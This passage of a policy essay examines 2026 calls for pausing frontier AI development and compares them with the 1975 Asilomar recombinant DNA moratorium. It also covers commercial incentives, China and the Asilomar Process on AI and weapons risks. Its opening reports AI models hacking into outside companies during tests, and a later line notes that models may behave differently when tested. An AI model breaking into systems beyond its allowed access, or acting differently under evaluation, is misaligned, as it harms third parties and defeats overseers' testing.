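Companies do not always act publicly after an incident, however. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, and Google disclosed it only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists this among several cases that summer. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations, and a Meta model hacked another company during a test. OpenAI's break-in was harder to keep private because Hugging Face had detected it independently. That attention and OpenAI's worries about Astra probably made a pause more likely.

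Anthropic's delay is the pause most likely to have been influenced by the statements. Amodei said that no incident had caused it. He had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, borrowed its title for his essays and described the delay as a step towards the policy he was proposing. But in June, before the employees' statement, Anthropic had already called for an option to slow down. The statement and the delay may both have reflected what the company's leaders already believed. They had acted on similar concerns before. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

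Apart from any signed statement, Anthropic's own data also gave it a reason to worry about recursive self-improvement. The company had let METR examine internal data and interview staff, and METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

### Who gains from a slowdown

Many critics suspected the companies of regulatory capture, or seeking rules that would protect them from competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He did not think the industry should police itself. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, said in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers do not use the most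 advanced models, so developers could save billions on training and sell what they already have. New rules might also hurt the Chinese and freely downloadable open-weight models that undercut the developers' prices.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its delay. The rise is weak evidence that slowing down costs a company little, because a major share index was adding Anthropic at the close of trading, which forced some funds to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay.

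Whether a law would favour Anthropic depends on its terms. A waiting period that applied only to frontier models would slow Anthropic and OpenAI before it slowed smaller rivals. Compulsory testing of every model would instead favour large companies, which can pay for tests more easily. Amodei's November proposals include both measures, so the suspicion of capture is fair until a bill specifies who must do what. He answered part of Karpf's objection by arguing that voluntary measures were insufficient and that only a law could make every company comply.

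Other critics complained that the industry was asking the government to stop work it could stop itself. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) described this complaint as having merit. Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship, told PYMNTS that he thought much of the alarm about recursive self-improvement was exaggerated, but that developers who really believed in slowing down were obliged to do so.

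The usual reply is that the companies face a prisoner's dilemma, in which any company that slows down alone falls behind, as Pichai and Tegmark had argued in 2023. The pauses of 2026 weaken this reply without refuting it. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and Anthropic delayed its next one by at least six weeks, with no guarantee that rivals would do the same. Companies can evidently stop for weeks, but no frontier developer has stopped alone for anything like the year or two that Amodei thought would greatly reduce the risk. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed *Pacing the Frontier* but partly agreed with the critics. He wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

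Competition with China raises the same dilemma between countries, and Sutskever wrote that pacing would work only if it was international. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* is more hopeful. It estimates that Chinese companies are about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not build on American work. They train on the output of American models, copy methods that American companies have already proved, and learn from published research. If American developers slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would slow down too.

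The effect on the American lead depends on how the Americans slow down. Limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the lead, though probably not eliminate it. Holding back finished models for six more months would leave the gap about the same, because Chinese companies would also wait six more months for new models to learn from. On these figures, Anthropic's six weeks would reduce the American lead by about a fifth even if every American company joined in and Chinese companies continued at full speed.

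These estimates are rough and untested, and they depend on American companies keeping their secrets. A Chinese company that stole a model's weights would not have to wait for the model's release. Anthropic told investors in its filing that it was delaying its next model to protect against such theft.

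## The dispute over whether AI can follow the 1975 example

By October 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all spoken in favour of a slowdown, and journalists asked the biologists how to arrange one. Fountain (2026), reporting for American public radio in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, called the difficulty a collective action problem, because "no one wants to slow down unless everyone does". In *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026), he presented the 1975 conference as an example of scientists solving a similar problem. Other writers thought the two cases were too different for the comparison to help.

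### How the biologists got everyone to stop

The biologists were competing too. Michigan Public quotes Alex Capron as recalling that the participants in 1975 "were mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work". A group that observed the moratorium while others ignored it could have lost a discovery to them, just as an AI company that delays a model may lose customers.

A participant has an incentive to break such an agreement if the gain from carrying on is larger than the chance of getting caught multiplied by the loss that would follow. In 1974 the gain was small, because scientists could not publish a forbidden experiment without exposing themselves, and they lost little by waiting for the promised conference.

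In a 2004 article for the Nobel Prize website, Paul Berg gave another reason why the agreement worked. He called the conference's recommendations "inconvenient", but wrote that the participants had a stake in seeing the research go ahead and in not leaving the rules to others. They were negotiating the terms for resuming work they wanted to do. AI companies are in much the same position, so 1975 is a better guide for them than a case in which scientists gave up a technology for good.

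Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* compares AI with mirror life, a recent example of scientists giving up a line of research for good. Mirror organisms would consist of mirror images of the molecules in all known life. Immune systems and antibiotics depend on the molecules' natural shapes, so even a harmless-looking mirror bacterium might spread unchecked. In December 2024, a group of scientists writing in *Science* urged their colleagues never to create one. Their lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators on a large US government grant for mirror-cell research.

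According to Mint, that moratorium has held because of five conditions: the field agreed that nobody could contain the harm, no commercial money had gone into the dangerous capability, the community was small, no state had staked its competitive position on developing it first, and the pioneers were willing to abandon their own work. Mint describes all five as necessary, but a single success cannot prove that. The biologists of 1975 did not meet the first, since they believed they could contain the harm. A temporary halt probably needs fewer of these conditions than a permanent one, but the conditions about money and states are still the hardest for AI to meet.

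### Public grants and private capital

According to El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia*, the people involved in 1975 were the National Academy of Sciences and scientists who understood the technology, while those involved in 2026 were very rich businessmen warning about techniques that only their own companies had mastered. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* similarly contrasts academics who collaborated across universities with AI engineers who work for private companies.

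Recombinant DNA research already involved some commercial interests by 1975. Cernea Clark (2025) notes in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer applied for a patent on their method in 1974, the year they signed the moratorium letter. According to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, scientists from companies such as Merck and General Electric attended the 1975 conference. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, traces disputes over commercialisation to the first prospect of cloning genes. But these companies were not leading the research, and nobody was yet selling a product made with recombinant DNA.

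Private money makes cheating more profitable. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Its example is Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus, and people died as a result. The Singapore Consensus cites the same two companies as rivals that share safety information, so the aircraft industry offers some support to both sides.

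The lack of a single public funder matters even more. NIH could turn the scientists' proposals into conditions on its grants without asking Congress. No agency pays to train frontier models, so a government that wants the same control usually has to pass a law. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) points out that governments already regulate other industries that can do huge damage, including banking, drug manufacture and nuclear energy. Private ownership therefore does not rule out control of AI, but passing laws is harder than attaching conditions to grants, as the failed recombinant DNA bills of the 1970s showed.

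### Few developers and rival states

Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes recombinant DNA as "a contained problem in a handful of laboratories". But frontier AI also has few developers. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index covered nine, and training a frontier model costs far more than splicing a gene. Cohen and Boyer's method was simple enough for many more laboratories to adopt, which was one reason to act quickly in 1974. Judging only by the number of developers, AI companies should find it no harder to coordinate than the biologists did.

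Rivalry between states is a more serious difference. The biologists reached agreement at an international meeting, and no president was telling the American participants that they had to beat China. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the stakes are higher between the United States and China than between companies. An AI company that stops may have to answer to its own government as well as its shareholders.

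This matters more the longer the halt lasts. American companies could all stop for a few weeks and keep most of their lead over Chinese developers, but a halt of several years would need an agreement between governments and some way to check compliance. The 1975 conference offers little guidance on either, because its participants could settle their terms without a treaty.

### Containment before and after release

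The biologists kept their bacteria in laboratories, where only trained staff handled them. AI is already in "our clinics, our courts, our classrooms", according to Observer. Nobody can apply laboratory precautions to a product that millions of people use at home.

The Irish Times raises the related problem that malicious people may ask an AI system to do harm. A weakened strain of *E. coli* protects the public if a careless researcher spills it, but a criminal could use a stronger strain. The organisers of the 1975 conference did not have to solve that problem because they left deliberate misuse off the agenda.

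The comparison works much better for the period before a company releases a model. The company can still decide who may use the model and which networks it can reach, as OpenAI did when it resumed training offline. If those barriers fail, the result is an escape in the biologists' sense. A rule about isolating models during training and testing could therefore borrow a good deal from 1975, but a rule about what customers may do with them would need a different precedent.

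Critics of the comparison sometimes exaggerate how well the biologists understood their hazard. Berg recalled that the conference had "few data on which to base a scientifically defensible judgment", and he later accepted that those who had seen no risk were right. In 2026, AI models had already broken into other organisations' computers, so the evidence that something can go wrong is stronger for AI than it ever was for recombinant DNA.

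The biologists' main advantage was that they could test their precautions and trust the results, whereas an AI model may behave differently during a test than in ordinary use. AI developers also disagree about which results would be bad enough to justify stopping work. This makes it harder to set the terms for resuming work after a halt, the part of the 1975 agreement that AI companies would most need to copy.

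### Publication and trade secrets

AI companies, unlike the biologists, can profit from work they never publish. Harvard International Review gives the example of OpenAI, which withheld details of GPT-4's training, citing both competition and safety. Such secrecy lowers the chance of catching a company that breaks a promise to pause, which makes every such promise less believable.

This may be the easiest difference to overcome, because an inspector can check a company's work without publishing it. The embedded evaluators that Dario Amodei proposed in September 2026 could confirm that a training run had stopped, for example, without revealing the company's methods to competitors.

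Full openness would also be a mistake. The biologists agreed to share their weakened bacteria because every laboratory that adopted them became safer. An AI company that published a dangerous model's weights would be distributing the hazard. But it could share its methods for isolating and monitoring models, which are closer to what the biologists gave one another.

### Berg's doubts about a second conference

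People have called for conferences like the 1975 one on many subjects, including stem cells and genetically modified food. In a 2008 essay in *Nature*, Berg asked whether such a meeting could resolve the controversies of the day. InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering* quotes him as answering that trying to find consensus among such contentious views would be "doomed to acrimony and policy stagnation".

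Berg had given his reasons in the 2004 article. The public learned about the danger of recombinant DNA suddenly, from the scientists doing the work, who also offered a plan for dealing with it. They finished before a lasting opposition could form. The later controversies involved economic self-interest and deep ethical or religious conflicts, so people had little reason to compromise. Berg thought that only politics, "where majority rule prevails", might settle them.

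He was writing about embryos, gene therapy and crops, and some of his reasons apply to AI more than others. Economic self-interest is an obvious obstacle, and so is timing, because companies, campaigners and politicians had been arguing publicly for more than three years by autumn 2026. Religious and ethical conflict is less of a problem, at least for containment, because hardly anyone thinks AI agents should be free to break into other companies' computers. The dispute is mainly about how likely such break-ins are and what it would cost to prevent them.

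The AI companies also lack the trust that Berg thought the biologists had earned. In his view, the scientists won "considerable credibility instead of cynical suspicion" because they raised the alarm themselves. The heads of AI companies raised the alarm too, but many critics suspected them of seeking rules that would favour their businesses. The Irish Times suggests that they might also want to emphasise their importance to national security. El Español reports the economist Paul Krugman's suggestion that Musk and Altman changed their minds because they expected the Democrats to win control of the House of Representatives.

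The Irish Times still supported the slowdown, because a proposal can be right even if the motive behind it is selfish. Such a motive does make people less willing to let the proposers write the rules. Berg's doubts are therefore a strong objection to letting the industry settle how to govern AI at a single meeting. They are a weaker objection to a narrow agreement on isolating models, especially if a government then enforces it.

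### Who defines the problem

Some historians and social scientists think the 1975 conference was a poor model even for biology. At a fiftieth-anniversary meeting in Pacific Grove in February 2025, the historian Luis Campos described three competing ways to remember it. As Cernea Clark reports, some people see a model of ethical self-government, others see a needless disruption of research, and a third group sees an elitist and self-serving attempt to escape outside control.

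Green takes the third view. He argues that calls for public participation frightened the biologists, so they redefined genetic engineering as a technical problem that only biologists could credibly discuss. He quotes a historical account in which "self-interest, not altruism, was most evident" at the conference. Participants who made no sacrifice would have looked selfish and invited stricter rules from outside.

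Green sees technology companies doing the same thing when they turn moral questions into engineering ones. His example is a group of 52 experts, only four of them ethicists, that advised the European Commission on AI. One of the four, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, was assigned to draft red lines for AI. Industry representatives who wanted a "positive vision" had the red lines removed.

In *Taking responsibility*, an essay in *Science*, the bioethics scholar Hurlbut (2025) is more concerned with public trust. He argues that the conference's legacy is its approach to scientific self-regulation rather than any particular rule. He thinks this approach may win scientists public acquiescence and autonomy for a while, but has ultimately bred distrust.

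Berg rejected much of this criticism. He wrote that the meeting had only a few days and had to concentrate on the experiments people were about to do. War, gene therapy and modified crops were "still far in the future", and the participants expected others to deal with them in time. He also thought that the presence of journalists had increased public trust.

His defence of the narrow agenda is fairly good, since a conference on every use of genetics would probably not have produced a containment scale. His answer that journalists were present is weaker. They could report the scientists' decisions to the public, but nobody at the conference represented the public in making them. The uproar in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the following year also suggests that the conference had not secured public trust.

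Observer argues that Cambridge is the better example for AI. The city's review board included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, the board recommended safeguards much like those of the 1975 conference, and biotechnology companies later settled in the city. Observer credits the clear rules, which may have helped, but Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology would have attracted such companies anyway.

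The board's work is good evidence that people without scientific training can judge a technical danger sensibly. It also suggests that the biologists' rules were reasonable, because outsiders who heard the evidence reached a similar answer. Observer would like to see citizens' assemblies on AI, like those Ireland used to break its deadlock on abortion. Cambridge could enforce its decision on laboratories inside the city, but a town's assembly on AI would have no power over a model trained in another state. It would need a national government to act on its advice.

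The organisers of the 2025 anniversary meeting tried to answer the critics by inviting a wider group. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) reports that 300 people from 25 countries took part, including artists, social scientists and members of indigenous organisations. They produced 27 "entreaties" on biotechnology, each of which needed support from only 10 per cent of participants.

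Making Science Public analyses the result using the philosophy of speech acts, which studies what people do by saying something. The scientists of 1975 promised not to proceed without containment, and NIH had the authority to turn this promise into a rule. An entreaty, by contrast, asks someone else to act. Its signatories commit themselves to nothing, so a regulator has no promise to enforce.

A wider meeting can also produce promises, but only if it includes the people who do the risky work and they are willing to limit it. The 2017 AI principles had a threshold of 90 per cent instead of 10, and they bound nobody either. Among the statements of 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* was a request by employees for a government to prepare for a slowdown, whereas Anthropic's announcement that it would delay its next model was a commitment.

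### The Asilomar Process

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre in California, has tried to adapt the 1975 model to AI. On 8 and 9 April 2026 it held a conference at Asilomar, where the biologists had met, on the dangers of AI in the nuclear and biological fields. According to the centre's *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026), the participants included people from frontier AI developers, American national laboratories and several foreign ministries. The organisers call the continuing effort the Asilomar Process.

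The organisers made two important changes to the 1975 model. They made deliberate misuse, which the biologists had left out, the main subject, and they wanted a permanent forum instead of a single meeting. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) explain that AI companies may be the first to notice a new capability, but weapons experts are needed to judge when it becomes a concrete danger. The day before the conference, Anthropic had unilaterally restricted access to its Mythos model. The organisers want developers and outside experts to make such decisions together.

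Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, call their aim "anticipatory arms control", meaning restraint before a technology takes a military form or becomes difficult to restrict. They think the debate has paid too much attention to the extremes of human extinction and a terrorist building a bomb in a cave with AI's help. They also worry about technically advanced states. AI might help one of them overcome an obstacle to building a nuclear weapon, or lead a government that already has nuclear weapons to believe it has a brief advantage over its enemy.

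In June the conference's secretariat published seven principles, which Berke and colleagues set out in full.

| Subject of the principle | Its main demand |
|---|---|
| Human survival | AI must strengthen the barriers against using nuclear and biological weapons |
| Nuclear decisions | AI must not start, authorise or otherwise cause the use of nuclear weapons |
| Nonproliferation and stability | New commitments should reduce the danger that AI leads to escalation, miscalculation or the spread of weapons |
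| Developers' responsibility | Developers should assess new capabilities before release and support stronger oversight as risks increase |
| Monitoring and verification | Use of AI must not weaken existing standards of evidence or human accountability |
| Global inclusion | Limits on access to dangerous capabilities should go with efforts to reduce the reasons for seeking them |
| Disinformation and attacks | Safeguards should prevent the use of AI for realistic falsehoods about these weapons or attacks on nuclear and biological sites |

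The principle on nuclear decisions is the most specific. Part of it repeats what the American and Chinese presidents promised in 2024, but it also states that armed forces should introduce new surveillance and command systems only if these have been shown to reduce the risk of nuclear use. This puts the burden of proof on the military, though it does not specify who would judge the proof.

The principle for developers is much weaker. It sets no level of capability at which a company should hold back a model, so a developer that already tests its models before release could claim to comply without changing anything. Because only the secretariat adopted the text, the companies present did not promise to follow it.

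Shaw and colleagues report that several leading AI companies and a number of states, which they do not name, have endorsed continuing the process. However, a company gives up little by supporting further meetings. The process also has no equivalent of NIH. The obvious candidates for that role are the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, but neither is working well. The 2026 conference to review the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement, after negotiators had removed every mention of AI from the draft. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no effective means of verification.

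The organisers write that the next phase must go beyond participants who were already convinced, because many AI companies and investors do not see nuclear and biological restraint as their responsibility. They also accept that a process led by powerful Western states and their richest companies would lack legitimacy, and that people who bear the consequences of new rules should help shape them. These concessions address part of the objection to the 1975 conference, but the April participants were still experts and officials.

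The center plans to hold a second conference in April 2027 with the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. Shaw and colleagues believe it is already time for shared standards and thresholds. If the next meeting produces a threshold and a developer promises to observe it, a government will have a specific threshold to turn into a rule.
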